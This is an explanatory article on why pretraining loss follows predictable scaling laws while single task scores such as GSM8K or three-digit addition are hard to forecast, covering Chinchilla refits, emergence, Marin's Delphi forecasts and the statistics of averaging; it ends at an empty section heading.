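# Why averages such as pretraining loss are easier to forecast than single abilities and behaviours

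## What does it mean to say that loss is easier to forecast than abilities?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training. In this stage, the model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of the largest runs at about $500 million.

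Training a large model is expensive, so developers want to know beforehand what they will get. They can use small, cheap models to forecast its pretraining loss, the average error at guessing the next token, quite accurately. Forecasts of whether the finished model will add three-digit numbers, write a working program or insult its users often fail. The usual explanation is statistical. Loss averages over a vast number of guesses, so the oddities of any one guess barely affect it, while a measure of a particular ability has much less to average over. This explanation is plausible, but it is more complicated than it first seems.

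### The loss, worked out by hand

Suppose a text begins "The capital of" and continues with four tokens: "France", "is", "Paris" and a full stop. A model reads from left to right and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Say it gave 0.05 to "France", since many other countries could have followed, 0.60 to "is", 0.80 to "Paris" and 0.50 to the full stop. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the four losses are 3.00, 0.51, 0.22 and 0.69. They sum to 4.42, and their average, 1.11, is the loss on this text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Some authors instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Here it is about 3, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among three equally likely tokens.

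No amount of training would bring the loss on "France" down to zero, because the text before it doesn't determine which country comes next. The part of the loss that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss, and the rest is the reducible loss.

A weaker model that differs only in not knowing the capital of France might give "Paris" a probability of 0.01. Its loss on that token would be 4.61, and its average over the four tokens would double to 2.20. Developers measure pretraining loss over far more text than this, normally text held out from training. Over a million tokens, the same difference on one token would change the average by about four millionths, so a model can gain or lose a fact without a noticeable change in its loss.

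### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of how much model, data or computation goes into training. The most widely used version has the form

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having a model of finite size, and B/D^β the penalty for having trained it on a finite amount of text. A and B set how large the two penalties are, and the exponents α and β how fast they shrink. Compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes, is roughly 6 × N × D. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and then trained a 70-billion-parameter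 model, Chinchilla, in line with their results.

Their constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from a published figure and refitted the curve. They traced the error to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early and to rounding in the printed constants. Their own values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, which give:

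| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 5.9 × 10^19 | 0.404 | 0.405 | 2.63 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10^21 | 0.182 | 0.175 | 2.17 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The bottom row uses Chinchilla's model size and amount of data. Each hundredfold increase in compute removes a little more than half of the reducible loss. This regularity makes forecasting possible, because a curve fitted to runs like the one in the top row can predict the loss in the bottom row. The individual constants are much less certain than the curve. The standard error on B is 1,293, more than half of B, and the estimate of the irreducible loss rose from 1.69 in the original fit to 1.82 in the corrected one.

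The claim has two conditions. The formula fits the Hoffmann data well, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions worsen as the compute gap between the small runs and the target grows. The curve also holds only for well-tuned models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) estimated scaling laws from models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how hard they searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate. They saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, and got an accurate one only when they tried 256.

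### Where the claim comes from

Developers measure particular abilities with downstream tasks, which are tests they score after pretraining, such as school mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions about law. On some of these tasks, small models score no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. Researchers now use "emergence" more loosely, for any sharp rise in a measured ability over a short range of model scale or training.

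The best-known statement of the contrast with loss came in the same year from the AI company Anthropic. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) described a "paradoxical combination" of predictable loss on a broad body of text and unpredictable specific capabilities, inputs and outputs. Its examples are now of historical interest, because later models have long since overtaken the ones it covers. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects on which guessing earns 25%, the versions of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters stayed under 30%, and the 280-billion version reached 60%. A family of Google models that wrote short programs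 went from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after hardly changing over the previous hundredfold increase in size. Some of this abruptness may come from the spacing of the models. A 280-billion-parameter model is almost fifty times the size of a 6-billion one, and a gradual climb across that gap would look like a jump.

The examples for inputs and outputs instead show gradual change. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict which criminal defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, though they thought nobody should use such models for this. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones; for COMPAS the ratio was 1.92. Accuracy on this task rose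 gradually with model size, as did the toxicity of generated text. The surprise was that the model had an ability nobody had thought to test for, which a better extrapolation method would not have revealed.

The paper offers an intuition for why smooth loss and abrupt abilities can coexist, though it says it is unclear when or why the jumps happen. Any one task is "a tiny slice" of everything a model might output, so it can change fast while the whole changes slowly. The paper compares this to daily weather and seasonal averages, a comparison that Dario Amodei, a co-author and Anthropic's chief executive, later repeated in an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly describes aggregate capabilities as improving predictably with scale and the arrival of specific ones as difficult to predict. The 2026 edition keeps the point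 and adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are.

### The argument in five premises

Written out, the intuition becomes an argument whose parts can fail separately.

1. Pretraining loss is an average over a very large number of items: tokens, and behind them the skills that lower the loss on those tokens.
2. Each item has its peculiarities, such as falling early or late, and these are largely independent from one item to the next.
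3. In a large average, independent peculiarities cancel.
4. What is left follows a simple curve, which a few small models are enough to fit.
5. A single task depends on one mechanism or a handful of them, so it has no such cancellation and its peculiarities show in full.

Premise 1 is true by definition, and premise 3 follows from premise 2 by probability theory. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether premises 2 and 4 are true.

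Independence matters because most downstream scores are averages too. If having many questions were enough for their individual variations to cancel, the score on MMLU, which has thousands, would be nearly as predictable as the loss. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* how it can be less predictable. They took a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scrambled its last layers in 80 different random ways, and trained each copy further on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, the copies split into two groups. One scored near zero because it never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25% or more. Every question requires the format, so all of them fail or recover together, and averaging over more questions doesn't remove the split. Premise 5 should therefore be read as a claim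 about questions that depend on the same few skills, more than about tasks that have few questions.

Premise 4 is a separate claim from cancellation, although people often conflate the two. Cancellation removes noise from a curve, but even a curve with no noise may not be simple, and could bend just beyond the largest model anyone has trained. There is fairly direct evidence that the simplicity has another source. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote the loss as the mean of single-token losses and tracked individual tokens in more than 110 runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A typical token's loss stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short interval and settled on a lower plateau, rather than following the power law. The average was smooth because different tokens dropped at different times, and it followed a power law because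 the learning times were themselves distributed as a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) also relies on the possibility that many abrupt transitions can add up to a smooth curve.

One detail in Wang and colleagues complicates premise 2. In the examples they show, the loss on the same token dropped at nearly the same time in three runs with different seeds. A seed is the random number that fixes a model's initial parameters and often the order of its data. If that holds generally, how late a token's loss drops depends mostly on the token and only slightly on chance. "Peculiarity" then covers both differences between tokens and differences between runs, and evidence that differences between tokens average out is not yet evidence that differences between runs do.

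### Three senses of "hard to forecast"

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) quotes Wei and colleagues' definition of emergent abilities and asks what "cannot be predicted" means in it. In research on downstream tasks, the phrase means at least three things, which call for different remedies.

Saying that abilities are harder to forecast can mean that their measurements are noisy. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested the last 30 saved versions, or checkpoints, of one-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. Accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points, even though training was almost over. A forecast cannot reliably be more accurate than this variation allows, and across 30 benchmarks, the noisier ones tended to have larger forecast errors (a correlation of 0.65). *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During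 LLM Pretraining* (2025) followed a 13-billion-parameter model and found that scores fluctuated between checkpoints throughout training in every category of task except translation. Heineman and colleagues got better predictions by averaging scores over neighbouring checkpoints.

Saying that abilities are harder to forecast can also mean that the outcome differs when someone repeats the training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined five sizes of the open Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. One test was continuing a repeated string of digits. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned to do it, but at different points in training. Among the smaller models, only some runs ever learned it, and more careful scoring would not have let anyone predict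 which ones. Zhao and colleagues found the same clustering into successes and failures when they used a continuous metric, so it is not just an effect of right-or-wrong scoring. In these cases one can forecast a probability of success at each size, but estimating it takes many runs, which nobody can afford with the largest models.

The trend itself may also fail to extrapolate. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. The others got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to show one, or stayed flat and then shot up. Cleaner scores and more seeds would not help forecast a sudden jump if the small models show no sign of it. The same task can also follow different trends in different studies.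 CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study's models and followed a clean trend in another's.

Premises 1 to 3 address the first two of these difficulties, noise and differences between runs. Extrapolation depends on premise 4. Averaging makes the loss vary less, but that alone does not explain why a curve fitted to small models still holds for a model trained with ten thousand times the compute.

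All three senses also depend on what the forecaster may look at. Most of these failures come from trying to predict a task score from model size, compute or pretraining loss. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked inside the model instead. Howe trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their seeds and timed when each acquired induction, the ability to continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence and copying what came next. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A simpler component, which attends to the previous token, formed earlier in every run, typically by 975 steps. The order in which the runs formed it almost perfectly matched the order in which they acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). The best rule based on training loss ranked the runs just as well but gave only 50 steps' notice, after the jump had begun. However, Howe's method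 requires knowing the mechanism behind the ability. When Howe built an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself, the component formed in all ten models that could not acquire induction, giving a false alarm each time.

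## How accurate are forecasts of loss, and of single tasks?

One of the strictest public tests of a loss forecast comes from Marin, a community that trains language models in the open. In 2026 it released Delphi, a family of models trained with the same recipe on compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. The team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and put a forecast for the largest on record before the result existed. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens. Its final loss came within 0.2% of the forecast, which was based on runs that used about a three-hundredth of the compute. Other researchers later tried to predict the same model's score on school mathematics problems from the smaller models. The standard method predicted about half the actual score.

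### Forecasts of loss

The small Delphi runs follow an IsoFLOP design, which fixes a compute budget and varies how it is divided between model size and training data. At 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, one model has 6.7 billion parameters and trained on only 7 billion tokens. With the same compute, a model with 1.4 billion parameters could train on about 35 billion. A larger model reduces the loss due to limited size but increases the loss due to limited data, so total loss is lowest at some intermediate size. Runs at several budgets show how the best model size and the lowest loss change with compute, and a forecaster can extend both trends to an untried budget. Delphi's recipe also uses a formula to adjust the learning rate for longer training, because tuning the largest run by trial and error would take too much compute.

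The 0.2% error is for a single run, the largest, at 10^23 FLOPs. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, looked at that run and six smaller Delphi runs that were also above the fitted range, three at 10^21 FLOPs and three at 10^22. They measured loss in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms, and averaged it over texts from many sources. Across the seven runs, the Delphi team's forecasts missed by 0.0182 nats on average. For a loss of about 2, an error of 0.2% is 0.004 nats. If both figures refer to the same test text, the forecasts for the six smaller runs missed by about 0.02 nats on average, five times as much as the forecast for the largest. The accuracy of the forecast for the largest run was therefore probably partly luck, though even 0.02 nats is a small error.

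Forecast accuracy depended heavily on the method. Li and Liu fitted the Chinchilla formula to the 81 Delphi runs at or below 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, and its predictions for the seven larger runs missed by 0.149 nats on average, eight times the Delphi team's average miss. When they used TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of numbers, to correct the formula's errors, the average miss fell to 0.0093 nats, though the miss on the largest run was 0.032 nats. Li and Liu had the advantage of working after the results were public.

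A curve that fits the small runs very well can still be wrong at larger scales. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs, including Delphi, and fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way. They then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. On the corrected Chinchilla curve, a 14-fold increase in compute from Chinchilla's scale would lower the loss by about 0.06 nats. Some of the difference between the curves comes from the usual fitting procedure, which stopped short of the best possible fit on all four sets. But on synthetic data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found curves within 1% of the best fit that still differed by a factor of 75. A forecaster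 therefore has to choose among many curves that fit the small runs about equally well.

Pre-registration is valuable because a team that already knows the answer can pick, even without meaning to, a curve that reaches it. Marin has repeated the exercise with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the team's forecast as a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active on each token. The finished model's loss was lower than forecast, which still counts as a forecasting error.

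A larger run, with 535 billion parameters, has been harder to predict so far. Marin's scaling law for it is based on four smaller models. Li and Liu compared the law with 14 measurements taken between 3.8% and 14.6% of the way through training and found an average miss of 0.058 nats. TabPFN's average miss was 0.079 nats when they gave it only the four smaller models, and 0.022 when they added the first five measurements from the large run. On 24 September 2026 the run was marked as crashed in the public log, a little past the last of these measurements. The comparison therefore covers only early training, not the final loss, which developers usually want to know.

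OpenAI had made forecasts of this kind three years earlier, for the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its researchers fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any of its results, they closely predicted its final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. They also used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. Smaller models could sometimes solve the problems in each group, which made GPT-4's results easier to forecast than an ability the smaller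 models lack.

### Forecasts of task scores

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words, is a harder target for the Delphi models. The largest solves 25.9% of the problems, while every model below 10^22 FLOPs solves between 0.5% and 2%. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%, to the scores of the smaller models and extended it. With models of up to 10^20 FLOPs, the forecast for the largest was 13 percentage points too low. Adding every model up to 10^22 FLOPs hardly helped: the forecast was still 12 points too low, even though it now had to reach only ten times further. (Their own method comes within 3 points. In it, a stronger model that has the full solution in front of it helps the small models choose each token of their answers.)

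A made-up example shows why scores near zero are a poor basis for a forecast. A sigmoid becomes a straight line if one plots the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), against the logarithm of compute. Suppose a model with 10^19 FLOPs solves 0.5% of the problems and one with 10^20 solves 1%. The log-odds are −5.29 and −4.60, a rise of 0.70 for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, they reach −2.50 at 10^23 FLOPs, a score of 8%. If the second model had solved 2% instead, the log-odds would rise by 1.40 for each tenfold increase and reach 0.31 at 10^23 FLOPs, a score of 58%. On the 256 problems that van Adrichem and colleagues used, the difference between 1% and 2% is two or three problems.

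Errors of this size do occur. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, the curve predicted a score of nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%. Across the model families and tests they examined, the standard method had a median error of 21 points. They focused on cases where the small models score close to zero, so this figure applies to hard tasks, and typical tasks may be easier to forecast.

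Forecasts of a task score can still be poor when they are made by forecasting a smoother quantity first. The Delphi team used this approach for GSM8K. It predicted the probability the model would give to the text of correct solutions, then converted this into a score using a sigmoid fitted to other, stronger models. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried the same approach. When they fitted both steps to small Delphi models alone, the predicted score stayed near zero and was off by 16 to 24 points. Adding 11 outside models gave a good conversion curve, but the final forecasts were still poor because small errors in the predicted probability became large errors in the score.

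Going from a score of 1.5% to 25.9% raises the log-odds by 3.13. Suppose the log-odds rise in proportion to the smooth quantity, and the forecast of the smooth quantity is wrong by a tenth of its total change. The log-odds are then wrong by 0.31, so the forecast score is either 20% or 32% instead of 25.9%, and the error has grown from a tenth to about a quarter. The approach also needs models that already do better on the task than the planned one, and a developer training the strongest model in the world has none.

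GSM8K and AIME are only two tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho surveyed 46 tasks and found that 18 improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. If those 46 were a random sample of all the tasks one might care about, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 54%. They were not a random sample, so even this range is too narrow. The count also describes the shapes of trends, not the size of forecast errors. A task with a clean trend can still be hard to forecast if the small models cover only the flat part of it, and a noisy task can be easy if its score barely changes.

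### A common measure of the miss

Delphi's 0.2% error on loss and the 13-point error on GSM8K are measured on different scales, so their ratio doesn't show how much easier loss is to forecast. The GSM8K error is 50% of the model's score of 25.9% but 18% of the share of problems it got wrong, and neither denominator is obviously right. Percentage errors on loss also look small because most of a large model's loss is irreducible. On the corrected Chinchilla curve, with 20 training tokens per parameter, loss falls from 2.42 at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs to 2.03 at 10^23, so a forecast of no improvement from 333 times more compute would be only 19% too high.

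A fairer measure compares the miss with the change that the forecaster was trying to predict:

relative miss = |forecast − result| / |result − value at the largest fitted run|

A perfect forecast scores 0%, and a forecast that nothing will change scores 100%. The measure has no units, so it works for both loss and accuracy. Adding a constant, such as the irreducible loss, to every value does not change the score.

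The description of Delphi's forecast gives the error in loss as a percentage but doesn't give the losses themselves, so the table below assumes that Delphi's loss follows the corrected Chinchilla curve. That curve came from other models and other text, so the changes and percentages for loss are rough. The GSM8K scores are published, and the only uncertainty is where between 0.5% and 2% the largest fitted model scored.

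| Forecast | Largest fitted run (FLOPs) | Target (FLOPs) | Change to predict | Miss | Relative miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, largest Delphi run, team's forecast | 3 × 10^20 | 10^23 | 0.39 nats (assumed) | 0.004 nats (assumed) | 1% |
| Loss, average of seven runs, team's forecasts | 3 × 10^20 | 10^21 to 10^23 | 0.23 nats (assumed) | 0.018 nats | 8% |
| Loss, average of seven runs, Chinchilla formula | 3 × 10^20 | 10^21 to 10^23 | 0.23 nats (assumed) | 0.149 nats | 66% |
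| GSM8K score, sigmoid | 10^20 | 10^23 | 24 to 25 points | 13 points | 51% to 54% |
| GSM8K score, sigmoid | 10^22 | 10^23 | at most 25.9 points | 12 points | at least 46% |

On this measure, the Delphi team's loss forecasts are far better than the standard forecasts of the mathematics score. The mathematics forecasts have about fifty times the error of the loss forecast for the largest run, and six or seven times the average error for the seven runs. The second comparison is more reliable because it depends less on one lucky result. The assumption about Delphi's losses would have to be badly wrong to close this gap. If the loss changed by half as much as the table assumes, the 8% error would become 16%. The last row is perhaps the strongest evidence, because the sigmoid missed about half of the change over a tenfold increase in compute, while the loss forecast covered an increase of more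 than three hundredfold.

In the third row, however, Li and Liu's plain fit of the Chinchilla formula missed about two thirds of the change in loss, which is no better than the sigmoid did on GSM8K. They used the formula only as a starting point for their own method, so this is not the best possible result with it. Still, it shows that a forecast of an average over a vast number of tokens can be poor, even when it is based on 81 runs that share a recipe.

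One weakness of this measure is that it depends on the scale used for the score. If the GSM8K miss is measured in log-odds instead of percentage points, the relative miss is between 20% and 30%, because the gap between 13% and 26% is then a smaller share of the total rise, which began near 1%. That is about half the figure in the table, but still several times the error on loss. The measure is also useless for a task whose score hardly changes, because it then divides one small number by another.

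### Averaging over tasks

Loss and GSM8K differ in more than the amount of averaging. Loss is a continuous quantity that improves at every budget, while a GSM8K answer is either right or wrong. Isolating the effect of averaging requires using the same models and the same kind of score, and changing only the number of tasks. Li and Liu come close to this with DataDecide, a public collection of models that combines 25 mixtures of training data with 14 model sizes. They used scores from models of up to 530 million parameters to predict the accuracy of models with 750 million and 1 billion parameters on each of ten question-answering tests, and on the average of the ten.

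They did this with TabPFN and with XGBoost, a common method based on decision trees. They gave TabPFN only scores from late in training in one version, and scores from throughout training in another. The table gives the errors in percentage points. Its middle column shows roughly how large the error on the average would be if the errors on the ten tests were independent. This is the square root of the sum of the ten squared errors, divided by ten.

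| Method | Mean error on a single test | Expected error on the average, if misses were independent | Actual error on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, scores from late in training | 2.66 | 0.97 | 2.51 |
| TabPFN, scores from throughout training | 1.90 | 0.73 | 1.62 |
| XGBoost, scores from throughout training | 3.74 | 1.28 | 3.40 |

With all three, the average was barely easier to forecast than a typical test. If the misses on different tests had been independent, averaging would have cut the error by more than 60%, but it cut it by only 6% to 15%. Averaging does protect against an unlucky choice of test. The better version of TabPFN missed by 0.5 points on MMLU and by 5.5 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, so its forecasts would have been much less accurate for someone who cared only about BoolQ than for someone who cared about all ten tests.

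The reason is that most of the errors were in the same direction. For the billion-parameter models, the better version of TabPFN predicted an average that was 2.44 points too low, and its total error was 2.46 points, so it almost never guessed too high. Most of these models scored higher than any model in TabPFN's data, and it did not extend the trend far enough. For the 750-million-parameter models, the error was only 0.78 points. Their scores came from 41% of the way through training, when they had used about as much compute as the largest models in the fit, so predicting them took hardly any extrapolation. The average covers only ten tests, whereas a loss covers millions of tokens, but adding more tests would not have corrected an error that all of them shared.

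## How much variation does averaging remove?

In Li and Liu's forecasts, averaging over ten tests removed much less error than it would have if the errors on individual tests had been independent. A short formula gives the size of this effect for any average. It also shows that a score on a few hundred questions and a loss over hundreds of millions of tokens are uncertain for different reasons.

### The variance of an average

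Take n items, such as the losses on n tokens, and suppose that each varies with the same standard deviation s, which is its typical distance from its mean. Suppose also that any two of them have the same correlation r, a number that is 0 for independent items and 1 for items that always rise and fall together. The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard deviation. The variance of a sum is the variance of every item plus the covariance of every item with every other. Here that means n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n²:

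Var(average) = [n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] / n² = s² [(1 − r)/n + r]

The term (1 − r)/n comes from variation peculiar to each item. Some items are above their means while others are below, so these deviations largely cancel, and the term shrinks as n grows. The term r comes from variation that all the items share. Averaging copies of the same deviation gives that same deviation, so this term doesn't change with n.

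Suppose the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats, and the test text has 10 million tokens. If r = 0, the standard deviation of the average is 3/√10,000,000, or about 0.001 nats. If r = 0.0001, it is about 0.03 nats, thirty times as much. A correlation of 0.0001 is far too weak to notice in any pair of tokens, but there are about 50 trillion pairs. The two terms are equal when r is about 1/n, which here is one in ten million. With r = 0.0001, the first 10,000 tokens bring the standard deviation down from 3 nats to 0.042, and the other 9,990,000 only bring it down to 0.030. (Physicists would call this average self-averaging only if r fell towards zero as n grew.)

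If we apply the formula to forecast errors instead of deviations, Li and Liu's results on ten tests imply a correlation between tests of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging even an unlimited number of tests would leave an error 71% as large as the error on a single test.

### Pass-or-fail tests

When a model gets a fraction p of questions right, each answer has a variance of p(1 − p). If the n questions are independent, the standard error of the score, meaning the standard deviation due to the choice of questions, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that solves half of HumanEval's 164 programming exercises, this is 3.9 percentage points. For one that solves half of the 30 questions in a year's two AIME papers, it is 9.1 points, so a model with a true ability of 50% could easily score 35% or 65%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 2,500 questions.

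This formula describes how much the score would change if someone wrote new questions of the same kind, not how much it would change if someone trained the model again and asked the same questions. Suppose 82 of the 164 exercises are so easy that every trained model solves them, and the other 82 are so hard that none does. Every training run then scores exactly 50%. If each model instead had an independent 50% chance of solving each exercise, scores would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The standard deviation can exceed 3.9 points only if the answers to different questions change together from run to run.

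In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers repeatedly fine-tuned a model (gave it a short additional training), changing only the random seed, and tested it on the same 1,000 questions each time. The usual formula gave a sampling error of ±3.4 points, but the variation between runs was roughly twice as large. Independent random changes in each answer could not have produced that much variation, so many answers must have changed together. The error bars that developers usually report with benchmark scores don't include this variation.

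### Averages over text, skills and training runs

The claim that "loss is an average, so the noise cancels" can refer to an average over the tokens of a test text, over the skills needed to predict those tokens, or over repeated training runs. These averages remove different kinds of variation, but people often treat them as the same.

Averaging over tokens reduces the error from happening to pick unusually hard or easy text. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) measured the error that remains with a validation set of 204,800 sequences and 838 million tokens. For a model with 50 million parameters, the standard error of the loss was 0.00063 nats. If tokens were independent and each had a standard deviation of 3 nats, it would have been about 0.0001. The measured error is probably larger because tokens in the same passage tend to be hard or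 easy together. A correlation of 0.009 between tokens in the same sequence would explain the difference, and would make the 838 million tokens equivalent to about 23 million independent ones.

Even so, the choice of text matters less than anything else for how smooth a scaling curve looks, because researchers score every model on the same text. If that text is harder than typical text by 0.0006 nats, every model's loss will be about 0.0006 nats too high. This raises the whole curve slightly without making it rougher, and the fitted constant E absorbs most of the shift. The shift therefore has almost no effect on forecasts of the next model's loss on the same text.

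One can check this by comparing two models. Suppose their losses on individual passages have the same standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ. The correlation is positive because a passage that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Over n passages, the sampling variance of the difference between their average losses is 2s²(1 − ρ)/n. If ρ is 0.98, the standard error of the difference is a fifth of the standard error of either average loss. The offset need not be exactly the same for all models. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the standard error shrinks as models get larger and train on more data, so the offset probably shrinks too. Such a gradual change would not make the curve jagged.

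Averaging over many skills could smooth the loss curve as models grow. Suppose acquiring some skill lowers the loss by 2 nats on the tokens that need it. If one token in 10,000 needs it, the average loss falls by 0.0002 nats, which is too little to notice. If one token in 50 needs it, the average falls by 0.04 nats, which makes a visible step. Testing on more text would not shrink the step, because ten times as many tokens would include ten times as many that need the skill. The step can be hidden only if models acquire many other skills at other sizes.

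Averaging over training runs would remove the variation caused by random seeds, but developers rarely do it. *SPICE* (2026) used a single seed for each configuration because of the cost, and lists several other recent pretraining studies that did the same. Most points on most scaling curves therefore come from one run each and include the effect of that run's seed. If the curve is smooth anyway, these effects must already have cancelled within each run, with the seed helping some skills and hurting others. Having skills appear at different model sizes would not be enough to make the curve smooth, because a bad seed could still make all of them appear at slightly larger sizes.

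### Unequal weights

Pretraining loss gives every token the same weight, but some skills affect far more tokens than others. For independent items with weights w₁, w₂, and so on that sum to 1, the variance of the weighted average is s² times the sum of the squared weights. An equally weighted average of n items has a variance of s²/n, so one can define an effective number of items:

effective number = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

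With equal weights, the effective number is n. If one item has a weight of 10% and a million others share the remaining 90% equally, the effective number is about 100, because the large item contributes nearly all of the variance.

The table below shows how severe this can be when an item's weight falls as a power of its rank, where rank 1 has the largest weight.

| Weight is proportional to | Effective number, 10,000 items | Effective number, 1,000,000 items |
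|---|---|---|
| 1 (all equal) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1/√rank | 4,028 | 277,500 |
| 1/rank | 58 | 126 |
| 1/rank^1.5 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

In the third row, a hundredfold increase in the number of items reduces the standard deviation of the average by only about a third. With equal weights, the same increase would reduce it by 90%. In the last row, adding items makes almost no difference.

The economist Xavier Gabaix applied this to national economies in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2011). He estimated that events peculiar to the 100 largest American firms explain about a third of the variation in the country's output growth. Economists had often assumed that the good and bad years of individual firms cancel out, so that swings in national output must come from shocks that hit every firm, such as changes in interest rates. If a country had a million firms of equal size, and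 each firm's output varied by 12% a year, national output would vary by only 0.012%. Actual output varies by about 1%. But firm sizes are very unequal, and are roughly proportional to 1/rank. With the effective number of 126 from the table, the same 12% variation in each firm's output would make national output vary by 1.1%.

Nobody has a list of a language model's skills and their weights, so the effective number of skills is unknown. It could be small, since word frequencies in English also fall roughly as 1/rank, and some abilities help with a large share of text. In Howe's tiny models, for example, the arrival of a single skill, induction, visibly moved the training loss, much as one very large firm moves national output.

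However, a skill adds to the variation between models only while some of them have it and others lack it. The most widely useful skills are probably among the first that models learn. Once every model in a comparison has them, the variation comes from rarer skills with smaller and more equal weights, so the effective number of items rises. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) report results consistent with this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They trained small models with seven seeds each and found that the variation in loss between seeds fell steadily as the loss itself fell. For one dataset, they put the standard deviation at 0.05 nats for losses above 7 and at 0.002 for losses below 3. But training also tends to be less stable near the start, which would produce the same pattern whatever the weights.

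The choice of test text also affects how much each skill counts in the average, since predicting computer code takes different skills from predicting news articles. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, used several validation sets to estimate which model size gives the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. Depending on the validation set, the estimates differed by more than 30% at the smallest budget and by more than 10% even at the three largest. The offset from using one particular text is therefore harmless only if the forecaster keeps to that kind of text, because a different kind changes the shape of the curve.

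### Repeated training runs

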